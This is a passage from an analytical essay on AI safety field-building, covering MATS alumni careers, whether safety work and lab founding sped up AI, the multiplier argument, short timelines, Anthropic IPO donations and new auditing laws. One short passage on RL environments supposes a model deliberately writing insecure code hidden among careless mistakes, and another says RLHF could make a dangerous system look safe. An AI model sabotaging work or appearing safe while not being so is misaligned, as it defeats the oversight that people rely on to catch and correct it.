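New organisations can relieve the strain if their founders know the field. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many MATS fellows, wants more good founders but doesn't think the field should urge junior people to become founders. Founders constantly have to make difficult judgements, with no mentor and little feedback when they are wrong. Nanda struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and that founding some kinds, such as training programmes and advocacy groups, doesn't require research skill. Kidd may be right that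 Nanda's standard would discourage some people who would succeed. But a founder's misunderstandings spread most easily through a training programme, because they reach every participant. Even *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues for more field-building, predicts very good results specifically from "thoughtful, high-context individuals", and a fast-growing field has too few of them.

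Kidd's last resort, cutting grants if growth goes wrong, would be harder on recruits than it sounds. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year while 10% of its members leave needs 350 recruits a year. If funders stop the growth, it needs only 100, and the programmes are training 250 more people a year than there are jobs for. Funders can avoid some of this by slowing down gradually and by telling applicants how uncertain the jobs are. They could also favour training that is useful elsewhere, although the most widely useful skills are the ones that AI companies want.

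How much of this risk is worth taking depends partly on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. MATS argued in 2023 that if there is plenty of time, it is wiser for the field to grow slowly and work carefully, but that if time is short, many teams need to try different approaches at once. The case for moving fast is a good argument for recruiting people who can contribute within a year, but a weaker one for recruiting beginners, who take up mentors' time now and contribute only later, perhaps too late.

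The kind of recruit the field needs may also change. Kidd expects AI systems to take over more of the work of running experiments. If they do, he thinks mentors may again look for fellows who understand the larger problem, which Habryka already wants them to do.

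## Does field-building speed up the development of advanced AI?

AI companies pay well for the same research skills that MATS selects for. Critics therefore worry that field-building brings dangerous AI closer, and they point to four ways this could happen. Recruits may take jobs in capabilities research. Safety researchers may make AI products work better. Warnings about how powerful AI will be may attract people who want to build it. And people who fear AI may start companies to build it more carefully than their rivals. Some figures exist on recruits' jobs, but the evidence on the other three is mostly history and informed opinion, even though their effects could be much larger.

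### Where the recruits go

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reported that 1.4% of the former MATS fellows in its survey worked on AI capabilities, which is one person out of 72. MATS had first published a figure of 7%, or five people. In a correction in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd explained that two of the five hadn't finished the programme in the period the report covered, and that two more had replied too late for the analysis. Adding the two late replies gives three out of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd thought that figure would mislead, because MATS had left out other late replies too. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

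More than half of the former fellows did not reply, and someone who has gone into capabilities research has a good reason to ignore a survey from a safety fellowship. If 10% of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply had gone into capabilities research, the share among all former fellows would be about 6%.

A much larger number caused alarm in 2025, when Kidd wrote in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that 27% of former fellows were at frontier labs. He then corrected himself. Of the former fellows working on AI safety, 27% did so at for-profit companies, a wider category than frontier labs. Since about 80% of all former fellows worked on safety, this group made up 22% of the total. Kidd estimated that about 2% of former fellows worked on capabilities at frontier labs.

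In 2026 a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who seems to work for MATS, reported that data tracking fellows' careers over time showed eight in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. This is less favourable than Kidd's estimates, which imply a ratio of about 40 to 1. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* puts the number of former fellows at about 446. If 2% of them worked on capabilities, that would be nine people, but if 80% worked on safety and the ratio were eight to one, it would be about 45. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since a capabilities role need not be at a frontier lab. MATS could settle the matter by publishing a count by employer and team.

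Some of these people would have worked on capabilities anyway. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd argued that most fellows were already heading for careers in AI, since they were typically graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also tried to deter people with other motives by paying much less than an industry internship, advertising mainly within the AI safety community, and requiring applicants to answer difficult questions about safety. These precautions are sensible, but the low stipend doesn't prevent fellows from taking highly paid jobs afterwards.

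The AIRCS workshops are a more worrying example, because their organisers looked for people outside machine learning. Adam Scholl helped MIRI recruit at these workshops between 2018 and 2020. He had his clearest effect on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, this person left a job unrelated to machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025.

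Scholl still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But he points out that a recruiter spends a few hours with someone who may then spend decades acting on the conversation, and has almost no control over what that person does. He also suspects that the people easiest to persuade quickly may be the most confused about what would help. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but in this case MIRI's recruiting probably added a capabilities researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

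### The break-even sum

Whether such losses matter depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. Suppose a programme produces S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers, and that k extra capabilities researchers cancel the benefit of one safety researcher. The net gain, measured in safety researchers, is

S − C/k

In 2023 Kidd put k at 5 to 10. He argued that most capabilities researchers work on things that do little to bring dangerous AI closer, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The commenter who gave the eight-to-one ratio put k nearer to 100, though they thought 10 was also reasonable. With 80 people in safety and 10 in capabilities, the results are:

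| k | Net gain, in safety researchers | Capabilities researchers needed to cancel all 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 78 | 400 |
| 10 | 79 | 800 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 8,000 |

The programme breaks even only if k is one-eighth, meaning that one capabilities researcher undoes the work of eight safety researchers. Few people would believe that about typical researchers in the two fields.

One argument for a high k is that safety is the smaller field. A reader of Bergal's post imagined 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a programme that sends 500 people to each. Safety would grow by 50% and capabilities by 5%. If equal percentage increases in the two fields cancel out, k for a small change is the ratio of their sizes, which is 10 in this example. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 in machine learning would give a k above 300.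 But the percentages may not cancel out. If safety needs a fixed number of years that hiring can't shorten, anything that brings advanced AI forward does lasting damage, however fast the safety field grows.

Kidd's estimate also refers to the median capabilities researcher, but the people a selective fellowship loses to capabilities work are unlikely to be typical. Someone on Anthropic's pretraining team does more to advance frontier AI than someone who works on image generation at a small company, so a k of 5 to 10 is probably too generous for the Anthropic researcher.

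An even greater problem is that one exceptional person can outweigh everyone else. Suppose that one of the 10 capabilities recruits does as much to advance AI as w ordinary ones. The net gain becomes

80 − (9 + w)/k

and it falls to zero when w is 391 for k = 5, 791 for k = 10, or 7,991 for k = 100. An ordinary employee can't have that much effect, but the founder of a large AI company might. If the company employs 3,000 researchers and 2,000 of them would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, the founder has added 1,000. That wipes out the programme's whole benefit if k is 10, and about an eighth of it if k is 100.

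An exceptional safety researcher can have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Job counts are a poor guide to the total effect because a survey of a few hundred people will probably miss an outcome that happens once in several thousand careers.

### Safety work that improves the product

The sum also assumes that safety work itself doesn't speed up AI. The usual counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people preferred. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method to teach systems what people want. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, and companies found that a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell.

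Habryka guessed in early 2023 that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI and greatly increased investment in it. He also thought RLHF could make a dangerous system look safe. A sceptic can answer that any company selling a language model had good reason to make it follow instructions and would have found a way. The disagreement is therefore about how many months or years RLHF saved, which nobody can measure directly.

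*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* states the objection in general terms. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A commenter on Bergal's post worries that whenever better methods make models more reliable, companies will give them more important tasks, so the danger will stay the same or grow. Methods that work on today's systems may also fail on systems much more capable than people.

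Start-ups face the same difficulty. Some sell "RL environments", simulated tasks that labs use to train their models. Habryka expects young founders who want to help with safety to end up in this business. His example is an environment for navigating Wikipedia. Its makers might promote it as a way to reduce false statements, but he would call it plain capabilities work.

One defender of such environments replied that current models make so many careless mistakes that nobody could tell if one were writing insecure code on purpose. Training these away would make deliberate mistakes easier to notice. The defender admitted that this training would also make AI companies look more competent than they are, and might prevent small accidents that alert people to a larger danger.

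Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka pointed out that this kind of business had only just become profitable and expected many more such companies within a year or two. The comparison also has the same weakness as the job counts, since two successful companies could matter more than many small non-profits.

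### Hype and the founding of the labs

In October 2022 Habryka wrote down his doubts about the field, which he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. He thought that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to excite people about artificial general intelligence, because those who heard that it might be the most powerful technology in history often wanted to build it first. He also believed that people worried about AI had made a very large share of the progress towards artificial general intelligence.

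He conceded that this could have another explanation. The community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas, and such people might have advanced AI even if no one had warned them about it. Nobody seems to have tested the claim about hype, for example by asking a large sample of capabilities researchers what first drew them to AI.

The founding of the leading labs is stronger evidence that field-building speeds up AI development. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. Elon Musk, who attended the Puerto Rico meeting, helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he thought DeepMind's owner, Google, was careless about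 safety. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In the last two cases, people who distrusted an existing developer created a new competitor.

Open Philanthropy, a safety donor, also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people still argue about the grant. A commenter on *What just happened* contrasts it with MIRI's research, which failed to solve alignment but, in the commenter's view, did not make the situation significantly worse. The grant was small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later, so OpenAI's growth probably didn't depend on it.

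It is much harder to say how far the labs brought AI forward than why their founders started them. Large technology companies were already investing in deep learning in the early 2010s, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so advanced AI would almost certainly have come without the safety movement. But OpenAI trained much larger language models earlier than most companies thought worthwhile, and ChatGPT pushed its rivals to move faster, so the movement may well have brought today's systems forward by some years. A commenter on Bergal's post concluded that if the founding of the three labs counts as a result of field-building, the total effect of field-building so far has probably been strongly negative.

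### Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices

Habryka acted on his doubts in January 2023, when he and a colleague announced that Lightcone's Berkeley offices would close at the end of March. Lightcone had opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, and between 500 and 600 people used them. Rent cost about $70,000 a month, and food and drink another $35,000.

Habryka said the offices were valuable only if the community around them was roughly on course to solve the problem. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made him doubt it much more. He now thought that helping the community grow was fairly likely to be bad for the world. He was especially worried about Anthropic, whose plan he described as doing capabilities research to gain influence and then behaving better than its rivals. The plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders,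 and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than the character of FTX's leaders.

The colleague also had practical reasons. Running two sites took up too much of the team's time, and the people in the offices had started few new projects together. Some newcomers seemed to be looking for a pleasant, well-paid job. The colleague further objected that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that would benefit most from Lightcone's work.

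The closure shows that a well-informed insider took the objection seriously enough to give up a large project, but it isn't evidence that the offices sped up AI. Habryka suspected that he was partly rationalising his discomfort at seeing a community he liked become more professional. He also continued to bring people together through Lightcone, which later opened Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mainly hosts events and charges for most of what it provides. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas more than 100 people had near-permanent access to the old offices.

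### A world without the movement

Bergal rejects the claim that field-building has done more harm than good. She argues that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it for everything else it produced, including most of the people who now work on catastrophic risks. She thinks that without the movement, advanced AI would have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have faced the danger "more blindly" and with less useful time to prepare. Habryka agrees that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the harms, and adds that the movement's long public record of concern has made it one of the few places people turn to for ideas about AI. He still finds it quite plausible that the net effect has been negative.

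Their disagreement depends on what people would have done with extra years. Bergal doubts they would have used the time well, since hardly anyone prepares for a danger they have never heard of. Scholl similarly can't imagine humanity surviving without somebody making the problem known, and he expects the first attempts to solve such a confusing problem to go wrong. These arguments are a good defence of having raised the alarm, but a less convincing defence of founding or funding particular companies, because people could have warned about AI without building it.

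Bergal's argument about the future is stronger. AI companies now have vast resources from people with no connection to the safety movement, so a few more engineers or another warning will make little difference to their pace. Safety research is still a small field, so each new researcher adds noticeably to it. A funder can accept that the movement helped start the AI race and still conclude that a course next year is worth funding. The founders' history is still a reason for caution, because they too expected to do more good than harm.

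### Concerned staff inside the labs

In a 2022 post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander described how strange the relationship between safety and capabilities researchers might look from outside. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to a single "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. The comparison supports treating AI companies with more hostility. The labs could answer with another of his comparisons, that aircraft makers also employ the people who stop their planes from crashing.

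Defenders of lab jobs say that concerned employees can set up safety teams, argue against reckless decisions and warn the public. One participant in an exchange on agrippa's shortform thought it would be a huge mistake to ostracise these employees. Another agreed that people inside the labs seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons.

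Habryka is more pessimistic. In 2025 he claimed that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic's large investment in safety has made little difference to how its models behave. He also thinks that working at a lab pressures researchers to understate the danger. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work had some value and that he would like more people doing it, there and at Kimi's developer. But he conceded that a company's reputation can change. When MIRI ran the AIRCS workshops, safety researchers did not yet shun OpenAI, and some companies that fellows join today may look just as bad in a few years.

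More than 1,100 lab employees had signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched. That is about three times the number of full-time safety staff that Glass.ai found at four labs, which suggests that the concern extends well beyond the safety teams. It also counts against the idea that working in the industry always keeps people from speaking up.

The letter is weaker evidence that concerned employees can slow their companies down. Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development that September, but Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned by then, and the executives may have had other reasons. The signatures also don't show how many of the employees came through a field-building programme. Many may have become worried only after seeing what the models could do. Better evidence would be a decision that a company changed because its staff objected, which the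 staff and executives involved are best placed to describe.

### Which programmes are most likely to backfire?

Habryka thinks some field-building programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad, and he offers a rough rule for telling them apart. A bad programme mostly sends people to places where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves. A good one puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He calls this his best short version of the rule and doesn't claim that it covers every case.

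The rule favours training journalists or independent evaluators over running a fellowship that mainly supplies staff to the labs. Anthropic's own fellowship would probably fail it, since many of its first fellows joined the company. MATS is harder to judge. About a fifth of its former fellows do safety work at for-profit companies, but some of those companies may sell tools for controlling AI, and non-profits can have bad incentives too.

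Where recruits end up is still a more useful guide than what they say they want when they apply. As far as Scholl could tell, the participant he spoke to had sincerely decided to work on safety. But this rule gives little weight to what a good person can achieve in a bad place, and a lab with no worried employees might be more dangerous. A funder could allow for this by paying for training for particular safety teams but not for general recruitment, which the labs can easily afford.

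## Is field-building worth more than doing the research oneself?

Someone who could run a good fellowship could often do useful research or policy work instead, so they give something up by choosing field-building, even if it does far more good than harm. The usual defence is the multiplier argument, the claim that bringing in several capable people achieves more than doing direct work oneself. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the simplest version. A person who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career, instead of spending that time on direct work, nearly doubles what they achieve in a lifetime.

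### What has to be true

The multiplier argument has four premises, and most objections to field-building attack one of them:

| Premise | Objections |
|---|---|
| Organisers can change other people's careers | People choose careers for reasons too personal or random for an organiser to affect |
| The recruits are about as able as the field-builder | Fast growth brings in weaker people |
| They would not have come anyway | Programmes select people who were already on their way |
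| Useful work awaits them | Jobs and mentors are scarce; recruits drift into capabilities research or easy problems; AI may soon do the work itself |

Complaints about unfair recruiting attack none of these premises. Manipulating students would be wrong even if all four held.

Moderate doubts about each premise can together greatly reduce the estimated gain from field-building. Suppose ten people change careers after working with a field-builder, and each is 80% as able as the field-builder. If 30% of them would not have done so without the field-builder, and half of those find useful work, the gain is 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.2 careers. That is still slightly more than the one career the field-builder could have spent on research, but far less than ten.

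The sum also leaves out what recruits gave up. One reader of Bergal's post had met dozens of people doing other worthwhile work who seemed to be under pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills. Someone familiar with Kairos replied that it had tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work would consider that work, without discouraging those who take one rejection too hard. The same person also mentioned two doctors with public health experience who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Even for recruits like these, a recruiter should subtract the value of the work they left when counting the gain from their new careers.

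### The BlueDot calculation

80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier with BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is in effect responsible for nearly 100 careers. That is about 14 careers for each of its seven staff.

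The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the courses produced ten careers, or 1.4 per staff member. But BlueDot dates from 2021, so its staff have not spent whole careers there. Seven people working there throughout would have put in about 35 years between them. To match that time with equally good work, each extra recruit would need to work for about four months if the rate is 10%, or three and a half years if it is 1%.

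No published study shows which figure is closer to the truth. The 100 careers that 80,000 Hours assumes are only 1.4% of everyone the courses reached, well below the 5 to 10% that Arb Research estimated for AI Safety Camp, so the assumption is not extravagant. But camp participants do months of research, and people who sign up for that may be easier to turn into researchers than people who take a short course.

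The figure of 1,000 roles is also surprisingly high, given that McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the entire field in 2025. Either former BlueDot students make up a very large part of the field, or 80,000 Hours is counting many jobs that he left out. Some students may also have had safety jobs before they enrolled, and later programmes would claim credit for many of those who did not.

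### Who should switch?

Bergal thinks many of the marginal hires at larger safety organisations would do more good by founding a field-building organisation, or by joining one early and helping to set its strategy. A marginal hire is someone an employer only just decides to take on. Her examples of larger organisations include Redwood, Apollo, RAND, GovAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

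The comparison depends on each person's marginal contribution. If a candidate turns down a research job, the employer can often hire someone nearly as good, so the field loses only the difference between them. Field-building organisations more often have no good second choice. Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and is relying on intuition. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders across the field broadly agree that many people in direct roles should be field-building instead.

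Bergal asked two leaders of Redwood Research for their opinions. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, didn't know how many marginal hires had the ability she described, but thought that those who had it should strongly consider using it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue field-building. He put more weight on researchers doing some of it alongside their research, because he thinks each helps the other. Redwood has an interest in the question because Coefficient Giving, Bergal's employer, funds it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant.

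Shlegeris also compared Redwood with MATS, as two approaches to getting more safety research done. Redwood mainly hired people to do research, while MATS trained people who mostly went on to work elsewhere. He found it very unclear which had achieved more, but called MATS "at the very least competitive" and said that any rule of thumb against joining it early had turned out badly. This is a notable concession, since he runs a research organisation himself. But MATS may have needed organisations like Redwood to succeed, since they supplied some of its mentors and hired some of its fellows.

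A person unsure whether to do research or field-building has a practical reason to start with research. 80,000 Hours says people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than the other way, and that a published paper impresses outside employers more than having organised a fellowship. One reader of Bergal's post proposed that funders reduce the career risk of field-building by promising chosen people $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they tried it, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The reader expected the scheme to cost little, because most of these people would find work within months.

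### The meta trap

Effective altruists have long worried about a "meta trap", in which a movement puts so much effort into recruiting, fundraising and advising that too few people do the work it exists for. If every recruit becomes a recruiter, the movement grows without achieving anything, so field-building multiplies a person's impact only if enough recruits eventually do that work themselves.

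AI safety does not seem to be in this trap. Research fellows far outnumber people training for other roles, and even most of the student organisers in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship have gone on to research. One reader of Kidd's 2025 essay on founders suspected that effective altruists had taken the warning too seriously and so undervalued field-building. A milder version of the problem is more plausible, since programmes can train researchers faster than employers create jobs for them.

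Another objection is that good research is the best way to recruit people. A convincing result shows newcomers that there is something to work on, and established researchers have asked for that kind of evidence. 80,000 Hours accepts that direct work can bring people in, citing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that started a wide public debate and probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. But it adds that an academic who has little interest in mentoring won't develop much talent.

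In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, nine of the 329 respondents listed Redwood among their main influences, and seven of them meant its bootcamps, according to Bergal's table. Redwood is a research organisation, but it had influenced this small group's careers mainly by teaching. More respondents named writing, with 37 listing Eliezer Yudkowsky's and 12 listing Nick Bostrom's. Both men were trying to work out the problem as well as publicise it. However, there were fewer experimental results to attract people in the years the survey reflects.

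A more serious complaint, made by a critic of MATS in 2025, is that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because people who set out to work on the central problem often end up working on something more tractable and useless. The critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd answered that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that MATS had consulted experts in their area and former fellows before making a difficult decision. The critic then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still thought that it, like most of the field, had the wrong research priorities.

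Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wishes the typical safety researcher chose more ambitious problems and blames job and funding incentives that favor less risky ones. Shlegeris replied that ambitious research can also be a waste. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had attempted its ambitious theoretical work, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because it took up people who could have done something better.

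These disagreements affect the multiplier. Someone who thinks most safety research is useful can expect an average recruit to do some good, but someone who thinks only a few neglected problems matter should expect most recruits to work on something else. That gives them a much better reason to work on those problems themselves, though they might still supervise two or three students closely.

### If AI takes over the research

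Training people is worthwhile only if they have time to use what they learn. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago". Both claims are about building AI in general, and safety research could take longer to automate because it is often harder to tell whether a safety result is right. Even so, recruits can hardly count on having decades of work ahead of them to justify the effort of training them.

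Suppose a year of field-building adds n researchers, each q times as productive as the field-builder would have been. They need d years of training, and AI makes their research unnecessary after T years. A year of field-building then beats a year of direct work if

n × q × (T − d) > 1

which means that T must be greater than d + 1/(nq). The BlueDot example gives n = 2.9 if the courses deserve 10% of the credit, and 0.29 if they deserve 1%. With one year of training, the time needed to break even is:

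| Credit due to the courses | Recruits as productive as staff | Recruits half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1% | 4.5 years | 8 years |

Even if AI takes over research in two years, field-building can still be better than doing the research oneself, provided that programmes lead to as many additional AI safety careers as 80,000 Hours assumes. If they lead to only a tenth as many, doing the research oneself is better even if AI won't take over research for four years.

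One reader of Bergal's post, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The reader would already give less priority to the earliest stages of the pipeline. Someone replied that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The first reader agreed that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that people who know little about AI safety would soon have nothing to add, even as managers of AI agents. When another reader asked whether short timelines favoured direct work, Bergal answered that they count somewhat against programmes for high school students, but that newcomers otherwise often do useful work within a year, including some university students.

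Bergal's figure of a year comes from her experience as a grantmaker, and many people take longer. A person who takes a course, then ARENA, then MATS with an extension could easily spend more than a year before starting a permanent job. Short timelines therefore favour recruiting experienced people, and favour the last stages of training over the first.

They also favour work other than research. One participant in the discussion argued that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, most of it by helping others understand what is happening, and some by building tools that help governments or companies coordinate. The reader who worried about 2028 accepted that the objection applies much less to policy and communication. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to do such work early. Some measures, such as agreements to share power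 or reforms of slow-moving institutions, are possible only before AI progress accelerates sharply, so nobody can leave them to a later AI system.

Demand for people who can explain AI safety to lawmakers has risen. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In autumn 2026, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. An explainer who is ready now could be worth more than several researchers who won't be ready until 2029.

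### The Anthropic donations

Whether recruits find useful work also depends on money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected Anthropic's employees, many of them sympathetic to effective altruism, to give billions once the company went public, and concluded that donations made before then would do more good. One reader of Bergal's post argued that when money is plentiful, the shortage will be of good people and projects to spend it on, which field-building produces. This reader wanted to begin as soon as possible, because programmes take time to set up and their graduates go on to start others.

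Anthropic's share sale came on 19 November 2026, about seven months earlier than the median forecast Kaufman had quoted. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. If 1% of that $112 billion went to field-building over five years, it would provide $224 million a year, compared with the just over $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

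Little of this money has arrived. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of what they give will go to global health, animal welfare or politics. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported that the founders can also withdraw their pledges and that the shares had fallen below their initial price within a week.

A larger fall in the value of AI companies would hurt the field's new recruits most. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent thought the chance was higher than 10%. Chen suspects the field's existing donors also depend on AI for their wealth, so they might have to cut their giving at the same time. A crash would probably also slow AI development, which would give the field more time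 but leave it unable to pay many of the people it had just trained.

Donors may also create jobs in only some parts of the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects little of the money to reach groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which oppose what Anthropic is doing. Some evaluators will refuse the money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, to protect its independence. A field-builder who trains people to check on Anthropic may therefore find that the new money is least likely to fund the jobs where independence matters most.

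Plentiful money could weaken the case for field-building, because employers can use higher salaries to attract experienced outsiders who never took a course. But those outsiders would still have to learn which safety problems matter, and somebody has to judge thousands of new proposals. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, says in the Associated Press report that KSL carried that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The people best able to do it are mostly those who already understand the research, and time they spend on grants is time taken from their own projects.

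## Is AI safety becoming a profession, and should it?

Even if new donations create many jobs in AI safety, the people who fill them will not belong to a profession in the way doctors or accountants do. Members of a profession usually have fairly stable jobs, training that employers recognise, shared standards of good work, and a body that can expel people who break the rules. By late 2026 AI safety had plenty of full-time jobs and several respected training programmes, but few shared standards and no body that could expel a dishonest researcher.

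The jobs are less secure than their number suggests, because most non-profits rely on a few donors and a lab can dissolve a safety team at any time. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, an August 2026 forum post, criticizes field-builders for focusing more on attracting people than on whether recruits find good managers and sustainable lives. The post calls burnout a real problem, though its author was only starting to study how the work affects people's relationships.

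A place at MATS is the closest thing AI safety has to a recognised qualification, since the fellowship is almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Unlike a medical degree, though, it mainly shows that a mentor wanted the fellow, rather than that the fellow has learned certain things. No outside body seems to accredit the field's courses, and nobody needs to take one to work in AI safety.

Professional standards in AI safety are patchy. Some researchers publish at conferences, where strangers review their papers, but many others post their results on a forum or a company blog. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* wrote that the field has no standard operating practices and rarely looks at how research teams in older industries work, which is too harsh on the researchers who publish at conferences.

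### The newer way in

People no longer have to enter AI safety through effective altruism or LessWrong. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes being a freelance web designer worried about what AI was doing to her trade. She decided to change careers after YouTube recommended a video about a scenario called AI 2027. The video was from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, so even a newcomer with no ties to effective altruism may arrive through an organisation that grew out of it.

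Older members are also changing what they call themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They think effective altruism pointed them to the right problem and that they no longer need it. The post presents it as a loss that people are giving up the habit of asking which problem matters most, a habit that a profession gives them little reason to keep.

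Outsiders still find it harder to get hired than to take a course. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, someone from public health reported hearing from several people that government workers are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If that attitude is common, it is strange, because the field wants governments to write rules and companies to follow them.

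### Jobs created by law

New laws are beginning to create safety jobs that do not depend on donors. In 2026 Illinois followed California and New York in regulating the developers of the most capable models. The three laws are very similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires an independent audit every year. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audit requirement applies to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

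According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditors will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls, identify serious departures from the rules and suggest improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. Such an audit checks that a company follows the law and its own safety framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. Lawyers and accountants could do much of the work, with help from people who understand the models.

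Few companies are big enough to qualify, so the audits alone will not create many jobs. If ten developers each needed a team of ten, that would be 100 jobs, about a tenth of McAleese's 2025 count of the field. The companies will need people too, since Cooley advises them to start organising their records of tests and incidents well before the first audit.

The auditors mostly do not exist yet. In May 2026 NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised standards for such audits, no certified auditors and no licensing. NetChoice wanted the audits removed from the bill, so it had reason to exaggerate, but people who favour AI auditing describe much the same gap. In Britain a government-backed consortium chaired by BCS, the computing profession's body, started work in June 2026. According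 to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its tasks for the first year are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different roles need, and work out what information auditors must get from their clients. Certification would come later. Illinois has given the industry about 18 months to do something similar.

A California law requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. This will bring professional discipline to one part of the field. A second law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for organisations that assess AI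 models, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

Legislators weakened the registry law's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids job negotiations only during the audit, and adds a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement. People in AI safety often move between the labs and the non-profits that test the labs' models. An auditor who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and the law relies largely on the general ban to prevent such conflicts of interest.

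### The insularity critique

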